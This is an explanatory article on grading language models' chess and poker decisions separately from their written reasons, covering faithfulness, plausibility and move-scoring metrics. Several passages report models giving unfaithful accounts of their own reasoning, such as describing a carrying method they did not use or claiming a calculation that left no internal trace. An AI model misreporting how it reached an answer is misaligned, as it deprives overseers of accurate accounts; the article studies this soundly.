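# Do AI models' explanations match the quality of their actions? Scoring moves and reasons separately in games

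## Why a move and its explanation need separate scores

A large language model is a program that writes text one small piece at a time, trained on a vast amount of text to predict which piece is likely to come next. With further training, such models can hold conversations, write software and play chess. When a model plays a game or makes some other decision, it usually also writes reasons, such as "this move wins a pawn" or "that bet is too risky". Anyone deciding how far to trust the model therefore has to judge both the action and the explanation.

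With human experts, a good move often reflects good thinking, and a sensible argument often leads to a sensible move. Both inferences fail often enough with language models that researchers have begun to grade their moves and explanations separately, mostly in chess, where a computer can grade every move.

### What counts as an explanation

An explanation is any text in which a model gives reasons for an action. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the word more strictly, for an account of why and how the model produced its output. The broad sense is more useful to an evaluator, who needs a name for the text before finding out whether it is a true account.

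Some explanations come before the action and some after. A reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, is an explanation that the model writes before its final answer and can read while choosing. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) introduces these traces to lay readers as streams of synthetic text and warns that the science of what they amount to is far from settled. A model produces a trace because the user told it to think step by step, the prompt contained worked examples, or training rewarded it for doing so. Barez and colleagues give the example of a model asked for the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12 cm. The model first writes that the third side is 13 cm, so that number is already in the trace when it adds the three sides to get 30 cm.

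An explanation written after the choice is different, because the user has seen the move and asked why, and the model answers with the move already in its input. The survey *Interpretation Meets Safety* (2025) also distinguishes reasons that a model generates along with its response from explanations produced afterward.

A little notation makes the difference exact. Write x for the input, t for the trace and y for the answer. *CRAFT* (2026), a paper on explaining decisions in mobile networks, describes a model that reasons first as

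p(t, y | x) = p(t | x) · p(y | x, t).

The model draws a trace, then draws an answer given both the input and the trace. For an explanation e that comes afterwards, the order of drawing is

p(y, e | x) = p(y | x) · p(e | x, y),

and no change to e could have altered y. A trace can alter the answer, but nothing in the formula forces it to. If p(y | x, t) comes out almost the same for every t, the model has ignored its own trace, and the text is an after-the-fact account that happens to stand first on the page. This does happen. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, found that in five small open models a simple classifier could usually predict the final answer from the model's internal activity before the first word of the trace existed. The classifier did worst on logic puzzles, where on the whole the trace helped accuracy most.

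### One position, three answers

The following chess position is simple enough to hold in the head:

`6k1/5ppp/1n6/8/8/8/5PPP/4R1K1`, White to move.

Chess programs exchange positions as strings like this one, in a format called FEN (Forsyth–Edwards Notation). Chess players label the columns a to h and the rows 1 to 8, starting from White's side. The string lists the rows from 8 down to 1, separated by slashes. Capital letters stand for White's pieces, lowercase letters for Black's, and digits for the number of empty squares in a row. The knight is n because k is the king. So `6k1` means six empty squares, the black king on g8, and one more empty square. Black also has pawns on f7, g7 and h7 and a knight on b6. White has a rook on e1, a king on g1 and pawns on f2, g2 and h2. A full string also includes whose turn it is, who may still castle, and a few counters.

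A move's name gives the piece and the square it goes to, so Re8 means "rook to e8". Software often uses the start and end squares instead, as in e1e8.

White has twenty legal moves, and Re8 is checkmate. The rook gives check along the back row and covers f8 and h8, Black's own pawns block the king's way forward, and the knight cannot reach f8 to block the check or e8 to capture the rook. Re8 is therefore the reference move, the one that a chess engine or a puzzle's printed solution gives as best. An engine is a program that evaluates positions far better than any human. It also reports a principal variation, the sequence of best moves it calculates for both sides. Here the variation stops at Re8 because the game is over. After the weaker Re7, a line might continue Kf8 Rb7, because Black's king attacks the rook and forces it to move.

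Suppose three models answer as follows.

- (a) Re8, because the rook checks along the back row, the pawns shut the king in, and the knight can neither block nor capture.
- (b) Re8, because it pins the knight.
- (c) Re7, because it attacks the f7 pawn.

*Move quality* is how good an action is by an outside standard such as an engine, regardless of the reasons given for it. Answers (a) and (b) contain the same move, so they get the same score. Re7 misses an immediate win, though White still has a rook against a knight. The number of points deducted for that depends on the formula used to turn engine evaluations into scores.

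*Explanation quality* is how true, relevant and complete an explanation's statements are, whatever action follows. The statement about the pin is false. A rook pins a piece only if the piece stands on a line between the rook and something more valuable. A rook on e8 attacks along the e-file and the back row, and the knight on b6 is on neither. The statement about the f7 pawn is true, since a rook on e7 attacks f7, but it leaves out the one fact that matters in the position. An evaluator who counted only false statements would give answer (c) full marks, which is why the definition includes relevance and completeness.

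*Agreement* is whether the explanation argues for the action the model took. All three answers have it. It would be missing if the model gave the full account of the mate from answer (a) but then played Re7. The explanation would be as good as before, but the move would be worse, and the explanation would support a different move. Researchers call this a knowing-doing gap.

*Plausibility* is how convincing the explanation sounds, which depends on the reader. A beginner who has heard that pins are strong may accept answer (b), but a club player will look at the board and reject it at once. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about medicine, where technical vocabulary may persuade a layperson while a doctor spots the flawed reasoning. It also cites studies in which people found models' explanations persuasive even when the model's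 answer was wrong.

*Faithfulness* is whether the explanation reports the considerations that in fact produced the action.

| Answer | Move quality | Statements true? | Relevant and complete? | Agreement | Faithful? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Re8, full account of the mate | Best | Yes | Yes | Yes | Text cannot settle it |
| (b) Re8, "pins the knight" | Best | No | No | Yes | Text cannot settle it |
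| (c) Re7, "attacks the f7 pawn" | Misses mate | Yes | No | Yes | Text cannot settle it |

### Why reading the text does not settle faithfulness

The last column of the table is the same in every row because at least two different processes could have produced each answer, word for word. The model that gave answer (a) may have worked through the king's escape squares. Or it may have seen thousands of games in which a rook lands on the back row in front of a boxed-in king, chosen Re8 because the position looked similar, without checking the knight, and then written the textbook explanation.

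The false pin could be a faithful explanation. If the model misread the string and placed the knight on f8, then Re8 would pin it, with the rook on e8, the knight on f8 and the king on g8 in a row. The explanation would accurately describe the model's mistaken reasoning, and the model would have found the mate by luck. The model may have chosen Re7 only because it attacks f7, or it may have found the move in some other way and added a true remark about it.

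Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that a wrong answer can come with a faithful explanation, and that a convincing explanation can misreport what drove the answer. Barez and colleagues are less consistent. They set four conditions for a faithful trace: each step must matter to the answer, the answer must depend on the steps, the trace must disclose all the critical causes, and the reasoning must be sound. They first say that soundness is not strictly required, since a model can itself reason badly, but shortly afterwards call all four conditions jointly necessary. Scoring games requires the first position, because otherwise an honest report of a misread board could never count as faithful. Their third condition also uses "complete" differently from the way it is used for explanation quality, where it means covering the important facts on the board. They call a trace complete when it discloses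 the causes of the model's choice, even if it leaves out computations that were not causally important.

A model can give a correct answer and a plausible explanation that doesn't match how it reached that answer. In *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Anthropic researchers looked inside one of the company's Claude models while it added 36 and 59. They found two parallel paths, one estimating the rough size of the sum and the other working out its last digit. When asked how it had reached 95, the model described the standard school method of carrying the 1, which the researchers did not find it using. They suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations people had written, but had to learn to add without such a guide.

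The same work found mixed results for traces written before the answer. When Claude needed the square root of 0.64, the researchers saw the intermediate step, the square root of 64, represented inside the model. When it needed the cosine of a large number, it sometimes claimed to have done a calculation, but the researchers found no sign of it. The second finding is weaker because Anthropic says the method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts. Still, the difference between the two cases could not have been found by reading the traces, so checking whether an explanation is accurate takes evidence from inside the model.

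### Where the distinction comes from

Researchers still cite Jacovi and Goldberg's account of the distinction between plausible and faithful explanations in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020). They trace "faithful interpretability" to a 1985 paper and credit the contrast with plausibility to work from 2017 and 2019. They complained that the field kept conflating the two, often without saying which one a study had measured.

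Many of the explanations Jacovi and Goldberg had in mind were heat maps, which colour the words of an input by their supposed importance, or sentences from a separate text generator trained on human-written explanations. Such a generator learns to write plausible explanations, but nothing ties them to the decisions they describe. Jacovi and Goldberg worried that a judge might read a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with its explanation, and take the explanation for the model's reasoning. In that setting, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome.

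They also argue that an explanation isn't faithful just because it helps people. A system could highlight random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon do better with the highlights than without them, because they would learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation. Yet the highlights would reveal nothing about how the model decided.

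Two of their rules apply directly to games. First, a test of faithfulness should not rely on human judgement of an explanation's quality, since people who already understood the model would not need the explanation. Second, it should not rely on whether the answer is correct, because an explanation of a mistake can be as faithful as an explanation of a success. In the example, a grandmaster with an engine could grade everything about the three answers except the last column. Jacovi and Goldberg also argued that faithfulness should be measured by degree, for a particular task or range of inputs, rather than treated as a yes-or-no property. Any explanation simplifies the process it describes, so a determined critic will always find some input where the two differ.

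Six years later their request is still only partly met. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, calls the validation of faithfulness an open problem. Nobody can observe the decision process directly, so each test relies on a proxy with its own assumptions, and the results vary with the task and the model. Experiments do support the distinction between faithful and plausible explanations. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked models to edit an input so that their own decision would change, and counted the edit as faithful if the decision did change. Larger models did better. But with one style of prompt, the edits were closer to what humans would point to and changed the model's decision less often, so grading by plausibility would have favored the prompt that produced less faithful edits.

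### Why games suit the question

Most decisions that people want explained are hard to grade. A diagnosis may stay uncertain for weeks. Two people can disagree over whether a post is hateful and both have defensible arguments, so grading a model's explanation against either argument would penalise a legitimate view. When there is no firm standard for the action and several explanations are acceptable, an evaluator cannot say much about whether the explanation matches the quality of the action.

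Chess removes much of this trouble. Parfenova (2026), in *Do Chess Explanations Reflect Model Decisions?*, chose it because the state of the game is fully visible, the legal actions can be listed, and an engine can judge each of them independently of anything the model writes. In the example, the short string holds everything relevant to the choice, so an explanation that relies on a piece not on the board is wrong. The list has twenty moves, so anyone can check whether the model missed a better one. Parfenova concludes from her experiments that plausible language, consistency with the move a model generated and correctness of that move are distinct properties.

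The engine in most of these studies is Stockfish, a free program whose developers say it is now so far ahead of human players that they can hardly measure the gap. Stockfish outputs an evaluation of the position, traditionally in centipawns (hundredths of a pawn), and the move it ranks highest. It gives no reasons, and even labels such as "blunder" come from websites that add them to its output. Stockfish therefore provides a very strong standard for judging moves but no standard for judging explanations.

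Software can provide part of that second standard. Hebbar, Oh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hallucinations on the Board* that it can check many of the statements in a chess commentary, such as where a piece stands, what it attacks and whether a move is legal. The supposed pin in answer (b) would fail such a check. Statements about plans or how well the pieces work together can't be checked in this way, so for those Hebbar and colleagues rely on notes by human experts.

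A drawback of chess is that people have written about it for centuries, so a model that has read some of that literature can write well about almost any position, even one it doesn't understand. Chess also has no hidden information or luck. In poker, a correct call can lose money, and in a bandit problem, where a player repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payouts, a sensible choice can yield nothing. Results from those games help show whether a finding applies to language models in general or only when they play chess.

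### How training can pull the two scores apart

This research often involves two kinds of training. Supervised fine-tuning further trains a model to imitate given examples, such as positions paired with a good move and a well-written explanation. Reinforcement learning scores the model's own attempts and makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. In the outcome-only version, the score depends on the final action or answer, not on the reasoning written before it. Answers (a) and (b) therefore earn the same reward, because both end in Re8. The reward can still improve the written reasoning indirectly when better reasoning leads the model to better moves. When the model finds the move without using the written reasoning, the reward does not favour accurate reasoning over inaccurate reasoning.

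Imitation also has a weak point, because the explanations a model learns from may have been checked only for their moves. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) describes QUEEN, a chess model that joins a small language model to a strong chess network. The researchers first fine-tuned QUEEN on explanations that a much larger model, GPT-5.6-Sol, had written for about 15,000 positions, after discarding those with illegal or bad moves. In later rounds, QUEEN analysed the positions after its candidate moves, another language model merged these analyses into a new explanation, and QUEEN trained on the result. The researchers compared the new and old explanations at the first move where their predicted lines differed, and discarded the new one if its move was illegal or Stockfish rated it lower. This filter did not check the sentences around the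 moves.

Bhaskar and colleagues then graded the moves, the predicted lines and the prose separately. QUEEN's estimated playing strength was 2697 on the rating scale of the chess site Lichess, close to the 2730 of a typical grandmaster there. GPT-5.6-Sol reached 2071 and Google's Gemini-3.1-Pro 2201. A model judge (a language model that grades against written criteria) scored each explanation from 1 to 5 on how well it used chess concepts and avoided invented ones. QUEEN got 2.76, Gemini 3.30 and GPT-5.6-Sol 3.61. The judge was GPT-5.6-Sol, which may have favored its own explanations, but that does not account for Gemini's lead over QUEEN. GPT-5.6-Luna also scored higher than QUEEN, at 2.94, though its playing strength was only 1822. Bhaskar and colleagues think that invented patterns can survive the merging step and pass from one round of training to the next, even as the moves improve.

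## Scoring the move

To grade a move, an evaluator first has to pick a measure, and the pick can decide which model comes out ahead.

### Legality and exact match

The most basic measure is the share of answers that are legal moves. It tests only whether a model knows the rules and can keep track of the pieces. In the example position, Re8 and an aimless king move both count as legal.

Legality also depends on how much help the model gets. In *LLM CHESS*, Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues (2025) let models request the board and a list of legal moves before moving, and allowed three attempts at a valid action. Models without special training for reasoning still lost 71.9% of their games by failing to follow these instructions, compared with 24.4% for reasoning models. In an earlier version of the paper, removing the list of legal moves lowered results against an opponent that moved at random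 by almost 30% for Grok 3 Mini and by 10% for o4-mini.

An unreadable answer is a different failure from an illegal move, but a single legality rate counts them together. Parfenova gave six models 200 endgame puzzles from Lichess. Qwen3-32B produced a legal move 4.8% of the time and Llama-3.1-8B 3.8%, but they failed in different ways. Qwen gave a readable move in only 6% of its answers, and four out of five of those were legal, while Llama gave a readable move in 74% of its answers, and about one in twenty of those was legal. Qwen's low score probably had more to do with the format of its output than with its chess.

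Exact match is the share of positions in which the model plays the reference move. It is easiest to check when moves are written as start and end squares. *ChessQA* (Wen, Tang and Anderson, 2025) uses this notation because each move has only one spelling, whereas the usual notation adds signs for check and extra letters when two pieces can reach the same square. In the puzzles used in *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the player had 27 legal moves on average, so a random choice would match roughly 4% of the time. The paper's trained models reached 53% to 55%.

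Exact match gives a move almost as good as the best one the same score as a move that gives away the queen. In Kolasani and colleagues' games, o4-mini at its medium setting found Stockfish's first choice on only 19.5% of its turns but blundered on only 4.2%. GPT-4.1-mini found the first choice on 4.1% of turns and blundered on 31.3%. The blunder rates are much more informative about how the two models play.

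### From centipawns to win rates

Centipawn loss is a way to give moves partial credit. It is the engine's evaluation after the best move minus its evaluation after the model's move, both from the point of view of the player who moved. The loss is a few centipawns for a nearly best move and many hundreds for a move that loses the queen.

But a centipawn isn't worth the same everywhere. Lichess gives the example of a 300-centipawn loss, which is a major blunder in an equal position and almost irrelevant once the game is won or lost. The site therefore converts evaluations into winning chances. Its formula simplifies to

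win rate = 100 / (1 + exp(−0.00368208 · cp)),

where cp is the evaluation in centipawns. At zero the win rate is 50%, and the curve is steepest there. Near equality one pawn is worth about nine percentage points, and at +900 it is worth little more than one. Two moves that each lose 200 centipawns can therefore get very different scores:

| Evaluation before and after | Centipawns lost | Win rate before and after | Points lost | Lichess accuracy |
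|---|---|---|---|---|
| +150 to −50 | 200 | 63.5% to 45.4% | 18.1 | 44% |
| +900 to +700 | 200 | 96.5% to 92.9% | 3.6 | 85% |

The last column comes from a second Lichess formula, 103.1668 · exp(−0.04354 · d) − 3.1669, where d is the number of points lost.

Under a threshold of 10 points, only the fall from +150 counts as a mistake, but the labels vary. Kolasani and colleagues follow Lichess in calling a drop of 10 points an inaccuracy, 20 a mistake and 30 a blunder, so the 18-point fall would be an inaccuracy in their tables. From an equal position, these drops correspond to losses of about 110, 230 and 380 centipawns. A player at +900 can lose almost 400 centipawns before the move counts as an inaccuracy.

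That tolerance is sensible for a single move, but over a whole game it can make a model's play look better than it was. Lichess warns that accuracy scores tend to be high in lopsided positions, even when the player converts the advantage clumsily, because most moves there barely change the winning chances.

Lichess fitted the curve to games among human players rated 2300, and a language model may not convert an advantage as reliably as they do. A user of the site's forum, in *Which centipawn calculation algorithm is Lichess currently using?*, points out that Stockfish's own documentation has a much steeper curve, on which a one-pawn advantage means about a 50% chance of winning and almost no chance of losing. If a draw counts as half a win, that is roughly 75%, compared with 59% under the Lichess formula. A reported win-rate loss is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the formula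 used. The engine's settings also affect the result. Kim and colleagues had Stockfish search to depth 25 for training positions and 30 for test positions, to get more precise evaluations where they measured results.

### Mate scores and illegal moves in averages

An engine reports a forced checkmate as a number of moves to mate rather than in centipawns, so the evaluator's software has to convert it to some large number before taking an average. Suppose the software gives Re8, which forces mate in the example position, a score of 100,000. If the engine puts the position after Re7 at +500, Re7 loses 99,500 centipawns, and that one answer adds almost 500 to the average loss over a set of 200 puzzles. On the win-rate scale, with mate counted as 100%, the same answer loses about 14 percentage points.

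Parfenova's appendix reports average raw losses from about 5,300 to about 66,600 centipawns for six models, each tested with three prompts that asked for a brief explanation, a calculation or a lesson. The highest average equals 666 pawns, while all the pieces a player starts with, apart from the king, are worth about 39. Parfenova attributes these figures to the conversion of mate scores and to "catastrophic legal errors". The averages seem to cover legal moves only. Llama-3.1-8B had the highest average with the brief prompt, under which it made just three legal moves in the 200 puzzles. Three moves that average 66,600 lose about 199,800 in total, roughly what two missed mates would add if each counted as 100,000.

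Because the raw averages leave out illegal answers, they are also a poor way to rank the models. Llama-3.3-70B with the calculation prompt has the lowest average loss, but it gave a legal move in only 10% of the puzzles. GPT-4.1-mini gave a legal move about half the time, and its average loss was more than twice as high.

For GPT-4.1-mini, Parfenova therefore also reports a cleaned version, which caps the loss for any answer at 2,000 centipawns and assigns that maximum to every illegal or unreadable answer. This is much better, but the average still combines how often the model gives an illegal or unreadable answer with how much its legal moves lose. With the brief prompt, 46.5% of the answers were illegal or unreadable, which contributes 0.465 × 2,000 = 930 centipawns to the average of 1,245. The remaining 315 come from the 53.5% of answers that were legal, so those lost about 588 each on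 average.

| Prompt | Legal moves | Average loss, all answers | Part due to illegal or unreadable answers | Average loss, legal moves only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief | 53.5% | 1,245 | 930 | 588 |
| Calculation | 41.5% | 1,398 | 1,170 | 549 |
| Teaching | 58.5% | 1,158 | 830 | 560 |

The calculation prompt has the worst overall average, but its legal moves were, if anything, slightly better than those from the other prompts. Parfenova's medians for legal moves are also close together, at 471, 459 and 463. Nearly all of the apparent difference in move quality between the prompts comes from how often the moves were legal.

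It is better to report the legality rate first and then the loss among legal moves, though a model that makes legal moves only in easy positions will then look stronger than it is. Win-rate loss solves the mate problem, because no move can lose more than 100 points, but the evaluator still has to decide how many points to deduct for an illegal move. When their benchmark asks a model to estimate the engine's evaluation, Wen and colleagues avoid mate scores by leaving out positions in which either side can force mate.

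### Rank among the legal moves

A normalized rank scores a move by its place among all legal moves, which the engine evaluates and sorts from best to worst. If there are n moves and the model's choice is in place r, its score is (n − r) / (n − 1), which is 1 for the best move and 0 for the worst. Only the order counts, so the engine's evaluations, including mate scores, need no conversion.

Ignoring the size of the gaps also makes the measure misleading. If Re7 were the second-best of the twenty moves in the example, it would score 18/19, or about 0.95, despite missing a checkmate. In a position where one move saves the game and 26 lose it, the best of the losing moves would score 0.96. In a quiet position, a dozen moves may differ by only a few centipawns, yet a model can drop from 1 to 0.6 for choosing one that is practically as good as the best. Small fluctuations in the engine's evaluation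 could also reorder those moves on the next run. Rank is most useful alongside win-rate loss, for telling whether a model usually picks from the top of the list.

### Which positions to use

How well each measure works depends on the positions. Puzzles suit exact match because they have one solution, which is why Wen and colleagues chose them. When Lichess generates puzzles, it uses its win-rate formula to check that no second move also wins. Wen and colleagues use only puzzles with solutions shorter than six half-moves (a half-move is one turn by one player). They score only the first move, so a model can earn full marks for a move that looks forceful without having worked out the reply.

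Puzzles differ from ordinary positions, though. They come from sharp moments in games, and a solver who knows that a position is a puzzle knows there is something to find. They also vary widely in difficulty. When Epoch AI gave a sample of its chess puzzles to human players, most of them with US federation ratings between 1700 and 2400, the two best each solved 75%. The sample was harder than the full set, and AI models scored 5.4 percentage points lower on it on average, so comparing people with models is fair only when both solve the same puzzles.

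Positions from ordinary games better reflect everyday play. Several moves are often reasonable in these positions, so win-rate loss is a more suitable measure than exact match. The source of the games still matters. Kolasani and colleagues' figures for blunders and best moves come from games against an opponent that chose moves at random. Such games can quickly become one-sided, and then many different moves win.

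Positions with several near-equal moves need the most care. If ten moves each lose less than two points, almost any sensible answer gets nearly full marks, while exact-match scoring credits only the one the engine happened to prefer. An evaluator can instead accept every move within a small margin of the best. These positions are useful for studying explanations because move quality stays almost constant while the reasons vary, but that also makes them nearly useless for testing whether better moves come with better reasons.

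Choosing a move is also only one part of chess knowledge. *ChessQA* has 3,500 questions in five categories: the rules, recurring patterns such as pins and forks, short tactics, evaluating positions, and choosing the most fitting expert comment. Only the tactics questions ask for the best move. Wen and colleagues found that 2025 models had persistent weaknesses in all five categories. Some questions ask which squares a piece attacks, and a move score alone would not show that a model gets these wrong.

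### Ratings from full games

A rating rewards what single positions cannot measure, which is playing well for a whole game. One blunder can undo forty good moves. The usual scale is Elo, on which the expected score of a player rated R against an opponent rated Q is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((Q − R)/400)).

A win counts as 1 and a draw as one half. Kolasani and colleagues hold the opponents' ratings fixed and look for the value of R at which the model's expected scores add up to the points it won.

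More than 50 models first played 30 games each as Black against the random mover. Only reasoning models scored above 50%. The best of them then played Dragon 1, an engine with adjustable strength, usually for 30 games at each level. OpenAI's o3, at its low reasoning setting, had the highest rating, about 758 on a scale tied to chess.com ratings.

Thirty games against an equally strong opponent determine a rating only to within about 124 points either way at 95% confidence, according to Kolasani and colleagues' margin-of-error formula. Narrowing the margin to 25 points would take more than 700 games.

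This matters for the newest models. The public leaderboard *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating* lists the following results, with some older models for comparison:

| Model | Date listed | Rating | Interval | Games | Legal moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (high) | September 2026 | 2003 | 1638–2367 | 5 | 100.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra (high) | September 2026 | 1996 | 1895–2096 | 61 | 99.5% |
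| Claude Fable 5.2 (high) | November 2026 | 1867 | 1637–2098 | 11 | 98.2% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash (medium) | July 2026 | 1889 | 1695–2083 | 30 | 99.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview (high) | November 2025 | 1963 | 1813–2112 | 51 | 99.7% |

All five intervals overlap, so the order is unsettled, and these figures don't show that the newest models play better chess than Gemini 3 Pro did a year earlier. Illegal moves are no longer the main obstacle for such models, though a model with a 98.2% legality rate still attempts one about every 55 moves.

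According to the notes to *LLM Chess*, the leaderboard that grew out of Kolasani and colleagues' benchmark, Elo ratings from different pools of players are not comparable, so the difference between o3's 758 and GPT-6 Astra's 1996 should not be read as progress. A match between models, like the Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash chess match announced in Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, can show which model is stronger but not how well either would do against people.

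A rating also measures the whole system that played. Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo* (2026) reports that QUEEN's rating falls from 2697 to 514 when the chess network inside it is removed. And because a rating sums up thousands of moves, an evaluator who wants to compare play with a single explanation needs a score for a single move instead.

### Why poker needs another standard

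A chess player loses nothing by always choosing the best move, but a poker player who bets only with strong hands soon teaches opponents that a bet means a strong hand. Good poker players therefore vary what they do with the same hand.

*GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) uses rock-paper-scissors, the simplest case, to distinguish two kinds of error. The best strategy is to play each option a third of the time. Against an opponent who does this, rock, paper and scissors all have an expected value of zero, so no single choice is wrong. But a player who always chooses rock will lose every round to anyone who notices. Provost and colleagues call this a frequency mistake, which means using an action from the best strategy too often or too rarely. An expected-value mistake is an action that the best strategy never uses and that loses money against a perfect opponent.

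The best strategy here means a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. If a player at equilibrium sometimes calls and sometimes raises with a certain hand, the two actions must be worth the same, because otherwise the player would gain by shifting towards the better one. This rules out marking single actions as in chess, so the model's whole set of probabilities has to be compared with those of a solver, a program that calculates an approximate equilibrium.

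*Solver-Guided Reasoning for Mixed-Equilibrium Strategies* (Wang, Beardsell and colleagues, 2026) uses several measures. To see how they differ, suppose that in one hand the solver calls 60% of the time, raises 40% and never folds, while a model always calls.

- Top-action agreement is the share of decisions in which the model's most likely action is also the solver's. Here they agree.
- The expected-value gap is the amount the model's choice loses, using the solver's values. It is zero, since calling and raising are worth the same.
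- The L1 distance is the average difference between the two sets of probabilities. It is (0.4 + 0.4 + 0) / 3, or about 0.27.
- Exploitability is what an opponent could win by playing the best possible counter-strategy. One hand cannot settle it, because it depends on what the model does with every other hand it might hold.

If the model always folded instead, the L1 distance would rise to 0.67 and the model's top action would no longer match the solver's. Folding is outside the solver's mix, so an evaluator can mark it wrong. Wang and colleagues describe a real case in which a model put most of its probability on folding a ten and a nine, a hand the solver never folds.

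Wang and colleagues asked models in eight configurations to state the probabilities with which the solver would choose each action in no-limit Texas hold'em. Without help, the average L1 distance between the models' probabilities and the solver's was 0.211, and their top actions matched 57.2% of the time. GPT-5.5 did best at its low reasoning setting, with a distance of 0.158, compared with 0.186 at its high setting. Gemini 3.1 Pro also did worse with more reasoning. The researchers then compressed the solver's decisions into a small decision tree and drew short written rules from it, each contrasting the hand in question with a similar hand that the solver plays differently. With these rules in the prompt, the distance fell to 0.100 and agreement rose to 76.1%. Adding the solver's numerical summaries without a rule raised the distance to 0.256.

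Measuring only agreement on the top action misses part of this improvement. Wang and colleagues looked separately at decisions where the models named the right top action both with the contrasting rule and with only the tree's path for the hand. The rule still reduced the distance by 38.8%, because the models divided the remaining probability better. Exploitability is harder to measure, and the researchers calculated it exactly only for their decision trees, in two complete endgames where the main tree could lose about 0.35% of the pot. These results don't show that the language models would play as they answered, since a model can state a 60–40 split and then call every time.

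Match results measure how well a model actually plays. To show how far language models are from equilibrium, Wang and colleagues cite the best result from Provost and colleagues, in which GPT-5.3 at its Extra High reasoning setting lost 16 ± 3 big blinds per 100 hands. The big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that start a hand. Each model played 5,000 hands against GTO Wizard AI, a program far stronger than human players. Strong professionals win about 5 big blinds per 100 hands against their usual opponents. GPT-5.4 lost 17.8, Claude Opus 4.6 lost 20.4 and GPT-4 lost 136.2. A player who folded whenever possible would have lost 64.6, less than half of GPT-4's loss. These results predate the models released since September 2026.

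Luck would hide such differences if the researchers only counted chips. They use a method called AIVAT, which estimates how much of each result came from the cards and from random choices, and removes it. This cuts the spread of the results to about a third. Since the number of hands needed grows with the square of the spread, about a tenth as many are enough. *PokerSkill* (2026), which tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 against the same opponent, reports about a thirtyfold reduction in the number of hands needed. Either reduction saves a lot of time and money, since 5,000 hands with GPT-5.4 took 636 hours of running time and cost $1,915.

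The benchmark has one large gap because GTO Wizard AI does not adapt to its opponent, so it punishes expected-value mistakes but not frequency mistakes. Provost and colleagues found that the language models mixed their actions far less than the solver did, which makes them predictable. An opponent who studied their habits could probably win more from them than GTO Wizard AI did.

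## Scoring what the explanation says

A chess engine can grade a move such as Re8 without the explanation. The explanation is harder to grade because it usually mixes statements that a program can check, such as which squares a rook attacks, with statements that take judgement, such as whether an attack is worth giving up a pawn. Some evaluators split the text into claims and check each one, while others give the whole text to a model judge with written criteria. The two methods can disagree sharply about the same explanation.

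### Splitting the text into claims

Hebbar and colleagues built ACT-Eval to check commentary on a single chess move. A language model first breaks the commentary into short factual statements. Each statement must include the moves that lead up to it, because "White can capture the bishop on g6" may be true only after two other moves. The model leaves out history, general advice and remarks such as "creates pressure", which make no definite claim about the board. A judge model then tests each statement with more than 15 chess tools, which show what stands on a square, what a piece attacks, whether a move is legal or how a chess engine rates a line.

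One example is the claim that a queen move to e4 centralises the queen, attacks a bishop on b4 and prepares an invasion along the e-file. The queen did move to the centre, but it does not attack b4 from e4, and a pawn on e5 blocks the file. ACT-Eval finds two of the three parts false and counts the whole statement as false, because one false part is enough.

Hebbar and colleagues therefore report both the share of parts that are false and the share of whole statements that are entirely true. When GPT-5.4 wrote without tools, 22.0% of parts were false and 53.9% of statements were entirely true. When it could consult the chess tools before writing, the share of false parts fell to 9.2%, but the share of entirely true statements rose only to 59.4%. The benefit of tools therefore looks larger on the first measure than on the second.

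ACT-Eval also makes mistakes. An error it reports is probably real, but its acceptance of a statement is much weaker evidence that the statement is correct. Four players with Lichess blitz ratings between 1800 and 2200 judged 50 of the statements without seeing ACT-Eval's verdicts. They agreed with 83% to 94% of its rejections but only 14% to 57% of its acceptances, partly because the researchers counted a player's "mostly correct" as incorrect. Of 29 statements that all four players confidently called wrong, ACT-Eval missed 21%, and the same judge model without tools missed 48%.

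*How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu, 2026) uses a measure that takes less work, called referenced-move accuracy. A language model lists every move that a reasoning trace mentions, and a chess program calculates the percentage that are legal. The result was 12% for Qwen2.5-7B before any chess training, 38% for Llama 4 Maverick and 70% for gpt-oss-120b. The paper checks pieces in the same way, by testing whether each one is where the trace places it.

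A low figure is a clear sign that a model has lost track of the board. A high figure is weaker evidence that it has kept track, since a move can be legal while every statement about it in the trace is false. The program also tests each move against the current position, so it can reject an opponent's reply or a player's second move that would be legal when played. Dionisopoulos and colleagues found that such cases were rare in the traces they reviewed, but a model that looked further ahead would produce more of them.

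### Win rates and predicted lines

Kim, Wang and colleagues first trained their models to write in a fixed format. For each candidate move, the trace lists what the move captures, whether it gives check or forces mate, how many pawns ahead the player would be, the player's win rate and the likely continuation. Because the format is fixed, a short program can find each claim by its position in the text, without a language model, and compare it with the rules or with Stockfish.

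Claims about captures and checks are scored as right or wrong, and a capture claim is right only if the trace gives the correct piece and square. For win rates, the training reward gives partial credit. A claim within 0.1 percentage points of the engine's figure gets full credit, and the credit falls linearly to zero for a claim that is 10 points off.

To compare models, Kim, Wang and colleagues use the *win-rate error*, which is the average distance between the claimed and the engine's win rates:

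win-rate error = (1/N) · Σ |claimed win rate − engine's win rate|.

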